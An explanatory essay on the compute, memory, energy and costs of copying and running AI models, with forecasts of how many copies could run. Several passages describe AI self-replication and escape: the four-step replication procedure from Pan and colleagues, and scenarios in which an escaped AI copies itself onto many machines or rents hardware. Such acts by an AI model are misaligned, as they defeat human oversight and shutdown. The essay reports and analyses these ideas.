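# The compute, energy and hardware needed to run and copy AI systems

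## What it means to copy an AI

A large language model, the type of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers in a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, as they could copy a film or a spreadsheet, but running the copy requires specialised chips, enough fast memory to hold the numbers, and a steady supply of electricity. The number of AI systems that can run at once therefore depends partly on physical infrastructure, and people who study this disagree about how soon that infrastructure will run short.

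Part of the disagreement arises because people use "replication" to mean three different things: duplicating the model file, starting another running copy to work alongside existing ones, and making more of the chips, data centres and power stations that running copies depend on. These differ enormously in cost and speed. An argument that predicts a billion AI workers because the file is easy to copy leaves out the chips needed to run them.

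Researchers who test whether AI systems can replicate without human help have had to make some of the same distinctions. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) requires the system to create "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality, on a machine it can reach. Copying the file alone is not enough, because the replica must be running and able to take instructions, and must keep running if someone shuts the original down. The definition assumes a second machine is available, and much of the dispute over replication is about where that machine comes from.

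### Training, inference and chips

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters. A developer finds them by training the model, which means running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting the weights little by little until it predicts the text well. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a figure of around 10²⁶ FLOP for recent training runs of frontier models, the most capable of their day. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, that much work would take about 400 million years. Our World in Data, using estimates from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, gives about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. This is the highest figure in the data, although many of the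 newest leading models have no figure.

Inference is the computation done each time someone uses the finished model. The model processes and produces text as tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. A chatbot's reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP by Ostrovsky's figure, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes as much computation as about a trillion replies.

AI companies do both jobs on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, and they quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because these chips vary widely, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases the conversion on rated speed. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and a chip with twice that rating counts as two H100-equivalents. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus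 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

The unit leaves out memory, which often matters more than arithmetic for inference. Capacity is how much data the chips' own fast memory can hold, and bandwidth is how quickly data can move from that memory to the processors. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which has 13.4 terabytes of this memory and a bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. A model processes a user's whole prompt at once but writes its answer one token at a time. In the simple version of the calculation, the chips have to read all the weights from memory again for every token. If the weights take up 500 gigabytes, each read takes the rack about 0.9 milliseconds. Faster arithmetic doesn't shorten this time, so the newer GB300 rack, which can do 50% more arithmetic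 on 4-bit numbers but has the same bandwidth, would take just as long.

### The price of a duplicate

The 500 GB figure is the size of Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone may download. It has about one trillion parameters, each stored in four bits, or half a byte. The file would fit on a one-terabyte laptop drive. It contains 4,000 gigabits, so sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes, if nothing slows the line down. A one-gigabit line would need a little over an hour. Storing the file costs about $10 a month at two US cents per gigabyte, which is roughly what large cloud companies have charged for years.

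The same trillion parameters stored at two bytes each would fill 2,000 GB and take 27 minutes to send over the 10-gigabit line. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes, and some may be much larger than Kimi K2.6. But even a file ten times the size of Kimi K2.6's would take little more than an hour to send.

Training the original model is a separate expense from copying it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, now SpaceXAI, spent $490 million training Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025. The estimate multiplies 246 million H100-hours (one H100-hour is one H100 chip used for one hour) by a rental price of about $2. A second method, which spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adds the cost of power, gives the same total. The electricity estimate takes the chip's maximum draw of 700 watts, roughly doubles it to cover the other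 hardware in the building, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and then takes three-quarters of the result because chips in training seldom draw their maximum. Multiplied by the number of chip-hours, that gives 310 gigawatt-hours, which Ostrovsky compares to a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans. Both cost methods rely on the same count of chip-hours, which is based largely on xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

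Training costs have also risen quickly. A separate Epoch AI table, in 2023 dollars, lists GPT-3 at $2 million in 2020, GPT-4 at $40 million in 2023 and Grok 4 at about $500 million. As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were rising 3.5-fold a year. The final training run is only part of the cost of development, because developers also use computing power for experiments, abandoned attempts and models they never release. Epoch AI found that final runs used less than half of the research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

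Whatever the true total, the developer incurs it only once. Further copies of Grok 4 need no more training, whereas every new surgeon has to go through medical school. Epoch AI calls this property "train once, deploy many" and derives its effect on economic output. Let *T* be the computation used to train a model and *I* the computation used to run it. Suppose that doubling the running computation, and so the number of copies, doubles the output. Suppose also that a developer can reduce running computation by using more in training, so that ten times the training computation cuts the running computation needed for the same output by a factor of 10ᶜ. Output is then proportional to *I* × *T*ᶜ. Epoch AI's earlier work put *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is 1, an economy that doubles its chips, and so doubles both *T* and *I*, gets four times the output.

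The tradeoff between training and running holds only over a limited range, typically a few factors of ten, and the derivation does not account for any fall in the price of what the copies produce. In the formula, *I* multiplies everything else, so if *I* is zero, output is zero, however much went into training.

### From file to running copy

A model stored on a disk does nothing until processors do arithmetic with its weights, and they can do that at a useful speed only when the weights are in fast memory close by. The laptop whose drive had room for Kimi K2.6 has far too little memory to run it well. Moving the files is one of four steps in the procedure that Pan and colleagues set out. The system must first gain access to the target machine. After moving the files, it must install and start the model, and then start the program that passes instructions to the model.

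Loading a model to run it takes far less hardware than training it. Developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each loaded instance needs a few dozen, according to Epoch AI. That is still a lot of hardware, and it stays occupied for as long as the model is loaded, even when no one is using it. How much of that hardware and electricity one running copy accounts for depends mainly on how many copies share the hardware.

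A loaded model normally serves many users at once. Each time the chips read the weights from memory, they can produce a token for each of several hundred users. Engineers call the requests processed together a batch. In Epoch AI's calculation for the 72-chip rack, with requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 tokens out, adding users raises total output until the batch reaches about 870 requests. Beyond that point, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users only slows the answers for everyone. With longer requests of 25,000 tokens in, this happens at about 130. These figures assume idealised hardware and don't account for the delays and inefficiencies of real systems.

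### Counting copies

The number of AIs in the rack depends on the question being asked. The rack holds one loaded set of weights, which may be producing 870 streams of work at once and will handle many thousands of requests in a day. Each stream has its own conversation and its own temporary store of what came before, and no information passes between streams unless somebody connects them. A user can close one without disturbing the rest. For questions about how much work AI can do, it makes sense to count streams, so "running copy" here means one stream. For questions about shutting an AI down, the streams are harder to count separately, because all 870 stop if the rack loses power. Pan and colleagues require a replica to outlast the original, and the streams would hardly qualify as separate copies by that standard.

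Converting streams into workers adds more uncertainty. A running copy doesn't read, type or sleep at human rates, so any figure for "human-equivalent workers" depends on how copies are compared with people. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers. Assuming instead that a human brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and dividing the company's computing power by that figure, gives about 100,000. Epoch AI also warns against reading the larger figure as 7 million lost jobs, because the AI systems of the time could not do many tasks, however much computation they used.

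### When more copies need more infrastructure

Starting another copy of an AI requires no new hardware as long as existing machines have room. Once they are full, a further copy has to displace other work or wait for new hardware, which is slow and expensive to build. A typical data centre with a power capacity of one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Building one takes about two years. Those figures assume that factories are already producing the chips and that a power company or gas turbines can supply the electricity.

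There are three main views on how many copies of an AI the world can run on its existing hardware before running more requires more chips, power stations and factories.

The hardware to run very many copies of an AI may already exist or be on its way. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that two years' production of computing hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps, or billions if the agents used cheaper models.

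Another view is that the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of chips and power, because every running copy uses some of both and other users already compete for them.

On the remaining view, lasting replication requires an industry that can reproduce itself, because chips wear out and power stations need fuel and repair. This problem goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines in the 1940s.

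## The view that existing computers can already run many copies

A developer that has finished training a model still has all the chips it used. Running the model takes far less computation than training it, so the developer can switch those chips to inference and run a large number of copies without building more hardware. This is the main argument that the hardware for very many copies already exists. The people who make it are mostly interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a professional can do at a computer, but the arithmetic applies to any language model.

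### Hardware overhang

An earlier version of the idea had nothing to do with training. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, took up a forecast that several well-known AI researchers had made. Computer hardware would overtake the human brain within a few decades, the forecast went, and once such hardware was cheap, somebody would write the software for human-level AI within about two decades more. (A "singularity" is a period of runaway technological change set off by AI.)

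Sandberg summarised their argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), and gave reasons to doubt that software follows so readily. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved comparably. He suggested that progress in AI might depend on rare insights, which ten thousand researchers might not reach in one year even if a thousand could reach them in ten.

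The number of copies that could run at the start depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware does, the first human-level AI will use about as much computing power as its makers can afford, which leaves little for a second copy, and the population can then grow only as fast as the supply of machines. If software arrives last, computers will have improved for years beyond what one AI needs, and its makers can run many copies immediately. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that AI would take off gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time it is ready there may be enough hardware to run AIs that think much faster than humans.

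Modern AI looks more like the case where hardware arrives last, since developers spend about as much computation on each new frontier model as they can afford. Sandberg's reasoning implies that there should be no overhang in this case, but he was considering the computing power needed to run the AI, and training turned out to be the expensive step. Even a developer that has spent all it can on training therefore has more chips than it needs to run the model when training ends.

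### From a training run to a population

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated that surplus in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposed that a human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared that number of copies to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the training run took only 100 days, the same machines could run more than a billion copies at once.

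Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the brain as a guide to how much computation AI would need, and he chose values that fitted AI arriving around 2036. His running cost was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. His training figure was ten times her central estimate of the computation available in 2036. With her central value for each, the same division gives 3 million copies. (Her central estimate of what training would require was higher still, so waiting for that much hardware would have raised the total, as Karnofsky pointed out.)

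Tom Davidson, then also a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the size of an actual model instead of the brain. To produce one token, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, so a model with *N* parameters needs 2*N* FLOP per token. Training includes the same forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic. Training therefore takes 6*N* FLOP per token, or 6*ND* for a run on *D* tokens.

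If the run lasts *T* seconds, the cluster must be doing 6*ND*/*T* FLOP every second. A copy that produces *r* tokens per second needs 2*Nr*. Dividing one by the other gives the number of copies the cluster can run:

copies = (6*ND*/*T*) ÷ (2*Nr*) = 3*D*/(*Tr*)

Whatever the model's size, a cluster that trained it on *D* tokens of text in four months can process 3*D* tokens in the next four months if it only runs the model. The number of copies depends on how those tokens are divided among them.

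Davidson estimated the number of copies using Chinchilla scaling, a rule named after a model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Under this rule, the best model for a fixed amount of training computation has about 20 training tokens per parameter. Setting *D* = 20*N* turns the formula into 60*N*/(*Tr*). Davidson assumed that GPT-4 had 5 × 10¹¹ parameters and trained for 115 days, or about 10⁷ seconds. He also assumed that each copy would produce 10 tokens per second, a generous allowance for everything a person reads, writes and thinks. These figures give 300,000 copies of GPT-4.

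One published version of this calculation mistakenly gives training compute as 2*ND*, which leaves out the backward pass. For the same 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, that formula would imply that GPT-4 has about 870 billion parameters and that the cluster could run only about 170,000 copies.

Under the 20-token rule, training computation is 120*N*², so the number of copies grows with the square root of training computation. Davidson imagined a GPT-5 with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and a GPT-6 that multiplied both by ten again. Each step multiplies training computation by 100 and the number of copies by ten, so the cluster that trained GPT-6 could run 30 million copies.

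Davidson assumed that GPT-6 would need 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, and Our World in Data puts GPT-6 Astra at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1/300 as much. With that figure and the same training time and token rate, the formula gives about 1.7 million copies. Davidson's forecast of the number of copies was therefore about 18 times too high, although 1.7 million is still a lot for one cluster.

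Davidson applied the idea to AI companies in Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, writing that a company that trains AI able to replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk on the same subject, gives a toy example in which the training chips can do 40 million forward passes per second. Each pass yields one token for one copy, so the chips could run 4 million copies at 10 tokens per second each.

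Popular versions of the argument tend to leave out how long a copy runs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, training a model takes about 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running one. But the total computation a copy uses depends on how long it runs. With Davidson's figures for GPT-4, the ratio falls to 1,000 only after a copy has run for 95 years.

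The claim makes more sense as a comparison of chips. If each loaded model needs a few dozen GPUs, a training cluster can hold roughly 1,000 loaded models. If each model serves several hundred streams, the cluster runs several hundred thousand copies, which is about what Davidson found for GPT-4 using a different method.

### Two forecasts for 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used prices to estimate how many AI researchers could run on AI companies' chips. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected the companies to have tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027 (the A100 is the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100). Renting an A100 cost about $1 an hour, and $1 bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo. If an A100 therefore produces about 33,000 tokens an hour, 30 million of them produce about a trillion.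 Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour would match the output of nearly 200 million people. He set aside half the chips for experiments and estimated that the rest could run 100 million AI researchers.

His allowance for human thought is a sixth of Davidson's 10 tokens per second. At Davidson's rate, the 100 million would fall to about 17 million. He also counted chips used for inference as well as those in training clusters. He expected the clusters alone to approach 10 million A100-equivalents and the stock of inference chips to be "much larger still".

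The most important assumption is that a token from a human-level AI would cost about the same as one from GPT-4 Turbo. Aschenbrenner defended it by pointing out that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release, so better software had until then offset the added cost of running larger models.

He also thought companies could run fewer copies at higher speed. He used an estimate from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that the hardware for *k*³ copies can instead run one copy *k*² times as fast. With *k* = 5, a company could replace 125 copies with one that works 25 times as fast, but its total output would fall by four-fifths. That could still be worthwhile for research where each step depends on the last.

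Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that the resources used to train the model could run "millions of instances of it", and that each could work at 10 to 100 times human speed unless it had to wait for the physical world or for other software. He matched this to the cluster sizes projected for about 2027 and gave no further calculation. At those speeds, a million copies would do the work of 10 to 100 million people. Amodei repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, but as a thought experiment about national security.

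Other writers now start from a population of this size and ask how it would grow. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes growth from 10 million digital workers to about 270 million in a year, assuming AI researchers make three years of progress in one.

### Why estimates for 2030 differ so much

Forecasts made in 2024 for the AI population of 2030 ranged from under 10,000 to about 6 billion. Most of them assumed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a figure from an Epoch AI projection, lasting 100 days. The projection has held up so far. Its figure for the largest run of 2026, 9.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is very close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

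The forecasts differ because they rest on different assumptions about how much compute it will take to run a much larger model. In the table, each copy produces ten words (about 13.3 tokens) per second, except in the row based on the brain. The square-root row uses the formula above.

| Assumption about running cost | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in proportion to training computation, starting from GPT-3 | 7,800 |
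| Cost per token rises with the square root of training computation | 21 million |
| A model 100 times the size of GPT-4 runs on 102 million H100-equivalents | 20 million |
| One copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an estimate for the human brain | 22 million |
| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

The projected training run uses about 9,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. If the compute needed per token also rises 9,000-fold, the larger cluster can run no more copies than GPT-4's cluster could. If it rises with the square root of training compute, the larger cluster can run 95 times as many, and if it stays flat, 9,000 times as many. This difference in assumptions accounts for most of the gap between the lowest and highest estimates. The remaining factor of about 86 arises because the low estimate starts from GPT-3 and the high one from the estimated number of tokens GPT-4's users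 were requesting.

The lowest figure, 7,800 copies, can be set aside because no developer would build the model it requires. That model would have about 100 quadrillion parameters but be trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3. The number of copies is 3*D*/(*Tr*), so it can stay the same while training computation grows only if the amount of training text never changes.

The estimate of 6.1 billion is harder to dismiss, because the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. But it assumes that software improvements cancel the entire rise in running costs over a 9,000-fold increase in training compute. Its starting figure of about 9 million tokens per second is also weak. That figure comes from multiplying a guess of 26 million daily users by 15 requests a day of 2,000 tokens each, so it measures how much people used GPT-4 and is a poor guide to how many tokens OpenAI's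 chips could have produced.

The three figures near 20 million agree partly by coincidence, so they are not fully independent confirmation of one another. At 13.3 tokens per second, the model in the square-root row needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which happens to match the estimate for the brain. The figure based on 102 million chips rises to 65 million if future chips spend less time waiting for memory.

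All the token-based figures also depend on the speed of the person each copy must match. Using typing speed, about 1.2 tokens per second, would make the figures more than 11 times larger. Copies can also work around the clock, so comparing them with people who work eight-hour days would triple the figures again.

### What changes the number in practice

The 20-token rule minimizes the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. A developer with hundreds of millions of users also cares about the cost of running the model, and so often trains a smaller one on much more text. This strengthens the argument that existing computers can run many copies, because for a given amount of training computation, the number of copies grows with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. The same computers can therefore run about three times as many copies of a model trained on 200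 tokens per parameter as of one trained on 20.

Long reasoning reduces the work each copy can do, because many models now write thousands of tokens before they answer. The conversion from tokens to workers depends on a model needing about as many tokens as a person would for the same work. If it needs 1,000 times as many, Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could still run, but together they would do the work of only 300 people. Aschenbrenner's allowance of 100 tokens a minute for each human-equivalent covers only the tokens a person would use, though he thought it dealt with this problem.

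This could matter most at the beginning. A developer can make up for a weaker model by letting it reason for longer, so the first AI able to do a whole job may do it very inefficiently. Davidson himself has said that the first AGI workforce could be smaller than the human one because each AI would take so much computation to run. If so, the large populations would come later, once developers had reduced the computation each AI needs.

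The developer will also want the chips for training the next model and for research experiments. The longer training runs already take a few months, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman says that some of the computing power would go to training larger AIs as well as to running more instances of the existing one. Aschenbrenner considered the need for chips to run experiments the most important bottleneck for automated research, and expected a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress about tenfold.

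Reserving half the chips, as he did, only halves the number of copies. If a company spent five times as much computation on experiments as on running its AI researchers, it could run a sixth as many of them as the formula gives. These are modest corrections to an estimate in the millions. A developer also usually has more chips than its largest training run used, which makes up for some of the loss.

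These adjustments don't change the basic conclusion that a cluster able to train a frontier model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and probably millions. The number of people whose work those copies could do is much less certain, because it depends on how many tokens the model needs for each job. A 1,000-fold difference in that token count would outweigh all the other corrections.

### One cluster or the world's computers

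Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks these estimates should instead count how many AIs could run on most of the world's computers, because the AIs would probably not stay on one cluster for long. If the weights leaked onto the internet, people everywhere would start running them. An AI that escaped human control might copy itself onto as many machines as it could reach.

Ordinary commerce could have the same result. A company whose AI can do any remote job can earn money directly from rented chips, so it can outbid cloud companies' other customers and spend the proceeds on renting more chips. Forecasters who count only the training cluster have answered that rival AI companies would compete for the same chips. Byrnes replies that this doesn't change the total, because if two companies with AGI bid for a data centre, it will run AGI whichever of them wins. The same forecasters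 have also suggested that a government might keep its AI on its own machines for security. Byrnes agrees that this could happen, but expects it to last only a few months unless the government quickly uses its AI to stop anyone else from building one.

The auction argument is convincing as long as each new copy earns more than the chips' previous use did. But each copy would earn less as their number grew, because they would compete for work and drive down their own wages. Some existing users would also pay a great deal to keep their machines. Bidding for chips would therefore secure a large share of the world's supply, but probably not all of it.

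Byrnes would estimate the population by dividing the world's total computing power, including home computers, by 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is about 20 AIs per H100 at the chip's rated speed. But he expects that AGI will not be a large language model. Most home computers have too little memory to be useful for current models, so an estimate for those models has to be limited to data centres. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI falls between the two approaches because it is based on one company's whole stock of chips.

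Karnofsky also expected that the AIs might not stay limited to the training cluster. The several hundred million AIs in his estimate could earn money, rent more hardware and become billions. He did not think people could prevent this just by running very few AIs, because the unused hardware would still be there for any AI that got loose. He used Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world with so much unused hardware.

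## The view that every running copy needs its own chips and power

Karnofsky's "dry tinder" is unused hardware. People who expect running copies to stay scarce think most good chips already have users, so a new copy can run only if one of those users gives up some computing capacity.

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A model's weights are non-rival, since a thousand companies can run the same file without using it up. Chip time and electricity are rival, because a second of a chip's time or a kilowatt-hour can be used only once, and neither can be copied over a network.

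The 72-chip rack described earlier can run about 870 copies on one loaded set of weights, so a copy doesn't need chips of its own. But each copy needs a share of the rack's processing time and space in its memory for the conversation so far. At 870 copies, all of the processing time is in use. An operator who wants 1,740 copies can run them all at about half the speed, take chips from another job, or order a second rack and wait for it.

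Because copies can be run slowly, a count of them is of little use unless it specifies how fast each one runs. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a world populated by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. He expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Hardware that runs one em at human speed could therefore run a thousand at a thousandth of that speed, but together they would do no more work in a day than the one.

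### The growth relation

Let *H* be the amount of hardware running the AI, in H100-equivalents. Let *e* be the number of tokens per second that each unit of hardware produces, and *w* the number of tokens per second that one copy needs to do its job. Then

copies = *H* × *e* ÷ *w*

A faster chip counts as more *H*. Better software and fuller batches raise *e*, and switching to a larger model lowers it. Longer reasoning raises *w*. The growth rate of copies is therefore the growth rate of hardware, plus that of efficiency, minus that of the output each copy needs. This sum is exact for continuously compounded rates or doublings per year. With ordinary yearly multiples, the growth in copies is the multiple for hardware times the multiple for efficiency, divided by the multiple for output per copy.

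Suppose a hypothetical company has 1 million units of hardware, each producing 1,000 tokens per second. If each copy needs 10 tokens per second, the company can run 100 million copies. Over the next year, the number of units doubles, output per unit triples, and each copy's needs rise by half, to 15 tokens per second. The company can now run 2 million × 3,000 ÷ 15 = 400 million copies, four times as many as before, on twice the hardware.

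Hardware has to grow exactly as fast as the number of copies when *e* and *w* grow at the same rate, or when neither changes. With no efficiency gains, the company would have needed six times the hardware for its 400 million copies. If efficiency had quadrupled and each copy had still needed 10 tokens per second, the company would have needed no new hardware.

An AI can also expand without any growth in the world's total stock of hardware, because *H* includes only the hardware that is running the AI. An AI that occupies a tenth of the world's chips could expand tenfold by taking over the rest, though only once. The same relation works for electricity if *H* is the power supply in watts and *e* is the number of tokens produced per joule.

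In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) used real trends to estimate that the computing power available for inference was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the efficiency of running a model of given ability was improving about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would make the "AI population" grow 25-fold a year. Measured in doublings, efficiency accounts for about 70% of that growth. They based the tenfold figure partly on prices. A million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 at its release in late 2022, and by early 2025 a million tokens from a better model cost $0.04.

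The calculation holds *w* fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that developers might prefer to run fewer, smarter models or let each one think for longer, and they expect total research effort to grow even faster as a result. They may be right about research effort, but either choice would reduce the number of copies. If each copy's use of tokens also rose tenfold a year, the population would grow only 2.5-fold, in step with the hardware.

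Similar arithmetic for a single date can make AI labour look very scarce. In *Compute as People*, the blogger Casey Milkweed started from an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia chips equivalent to about 4 million H100s were in place at the end of 2024. Milkweed calculated that, on tasks models could already do, one H100 could do an hour of a human expert's work in half an hour. Together, the chips could therefore do the work of 8 million people, less than 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

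The half-hour figure is uncertain because it depends on the price of renting a chip. Milkweed found that about $6 of model use replaced an hour of labour, and that Amazon charged roughly twice that to rent an H100 for an hour. At the $2 an hour that Epoch AI used in costing Grok 4, $6 buys three hours, and the chips could cover 1.3 million people rather than 8 million. Chips can also work all night, which would raise the number. Milkweed didn't expect the shortage to last. If inference costs kept falling tenfold a year, the chips could cover 10% of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027. That forecast also assumes that each job keeps needing the same amount of output.

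### Train once, deploy many

A developer can improve efficiency without any new ideas by using more compute for training. The "train once, deploy many" property matters here, and Epoch AI illustrates it with four versions of a model. Version A uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and another 10²⁶ for running. In version B, the simplest case of the scarcity view, the developer doubles the output from the same weights, which requires twice as many copies and therefore 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for running.

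In version C, the developer spends the extra 10²⁶ FLOP on training instead. If the exponent *c* in Epoch AI's formula is 1, the better-trained model produces as much as version B but uses only the original 10²⁶ FLOP to run. Version D doubles both training and running computation, which gives the fourfold output already described.

B and C cost the same in this example, but C is cheaper over a longer period because additional copies use chip time for as long as they run, while the developer pays for the additional training once and every copy benefits. One way to use more training and less computation per job is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Developers can also train less and use more computation on every job, by having a model write out its reasoning or try a problem several times and keep the best answer.

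Epoch AI shows that output still grows faster than total computation even if the tradeoff between training and running computation holds only while their ratio stays within fixed limits.

Epoch AI also works out what would happen in a toy economy where AIs make the chips, the chips never wear out, and all output goes into making more of them. Let *K* be the stock of chips and *T* the training computation accumulated so far. With *c* = 1 and half the chips assigned to training,

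d*K*/d*t* = ½*KT* and d*T*/d*t* = ½*K*

If *K* and *T* both start at 1, the stock of chips first doubles after 1.05 units of time. The second doubling takes 0.65 units and the third 0.43, and at 3.14 units the stock becomes infinite. No real economy could do this, and the equations leave out raw materials and the time needed to build factories. But growth in the toy economy accelerates even though every copy always needs its share of a chip, because the copies make chips and further training makes them better at it.

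Efficiency gains must stop eventually. Epoch AI suggests that no system could produce an original token with less than about 1 FLOP. A model with 500 billion parameters, Davidson's figure for GPT-4, uses about a trillion FLOP per token. If software became ten times more efficient each year, it would get from a trillion to 1 in twelve years, but some more practical limit would presumably stop it long before that. Once the gains stopped, the number of copies could grow only as fast as the hardware running them, unless each copy could do its job with fewer tokens.

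### What a copy has to earn

The growth relation gives the number of copies that could run. How many copies anyone would pay to run is a different matter, and Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, treats it as an ordinary investment decision. Investors buy computers to do human jobs for as long as a machine worker earns more than its computer costs to own. Hanson leaves out electricity and wear, so the cost of owning a computer for a year is the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper:

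annual earnings = price × (interest rate + rate of decline in computer prices)

Suppose a computer that can do one person's job costs $10,000, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. The machine has to earn about $4,000 a year to cover interest and its loss in value. If it earns more, investors add machines, and the extra labour pushes wages down until each machine earns about $4,000. Two years later the computer costs $5,000, and the wage has fallen to about $2,000, including for any person who competes for the same job.

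In Hanson's model, with values Hanson considers conservative, machine workers raise economic growth from 4.3% a year to 45%, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The machine workforce grows even faster, more than doubling each year, because wages fall while output rises. Each machine worker needs the same amount of computer hardware, so hardware grows as fast as the workforce. The workforce can therefore grow very fast even though every worker needs its own hardware, provided that computers are quick to build. Hanson assumes that factories can produce them instantly, and this is the assumption that most needs checking for chips and power stations.

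In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling, assuming very efficient hardware. He also expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of these combined costs. At present, a copy's earnings go mostly towards equipment. The one-gigawatt data centre in Epoch AI's figures costs $38 billion up front. Even spread over ten years, that is $3.8 billion a year, about four times the $0.9 billion a year it costs to operate.

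In a passage of the book reprinted by Econlib, Hanson writes that competition would bring wages "to near the full cost of the computer hardware". He assumes that enough ems are willing to be copied and that they don't band together to limit their numbers. With current AI, whoever owns the weights decides how many copies to run. A company with the only model able to do a certain job could run fewer copies and charge more for each. Competition from rival models would push the price back towards cost, especially if anyone could download one of them, as with Kimi K2.6.

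When chip factories can't keep up with demand, hardware costs rise to meet what the copies earn. Companies whose copies earn more than their chips cost bid for more chips, which pushes up rents until the least valuable copy still running earns barely enough to cover its rent. The owners of the chips collect the profit.

Other inputs may run short before chips do. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* says that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. If AI workers multiply but the railways and factories they work with don't, each additional worker adds less output. If output rises with the square root of the number of workers, for example, quadrupling the workforce halves the wage, and owners might stop adding copies while chips were still for sale. The article predicts that faster innovation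 will offset this for a time. In the long run, it says, land and energy are the limits, and the energy an AI needs sets the lowest possible cost of labour.

### Whether a runaway AI could get chips

The best-known version of the scarcity argument is a joke the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, in the summer of 2023, when AI chips were in short supply worldwide. Asked what would change his mind about the danger of AI, he said he liked to imagine a hostile baby AGI in a Californian laboratory whose plans for world conquest stall because Nvidia has sold out and it "literally can't get chips". He said he would be alarmed if an AI started to build its own chip plants or a fusion generator.

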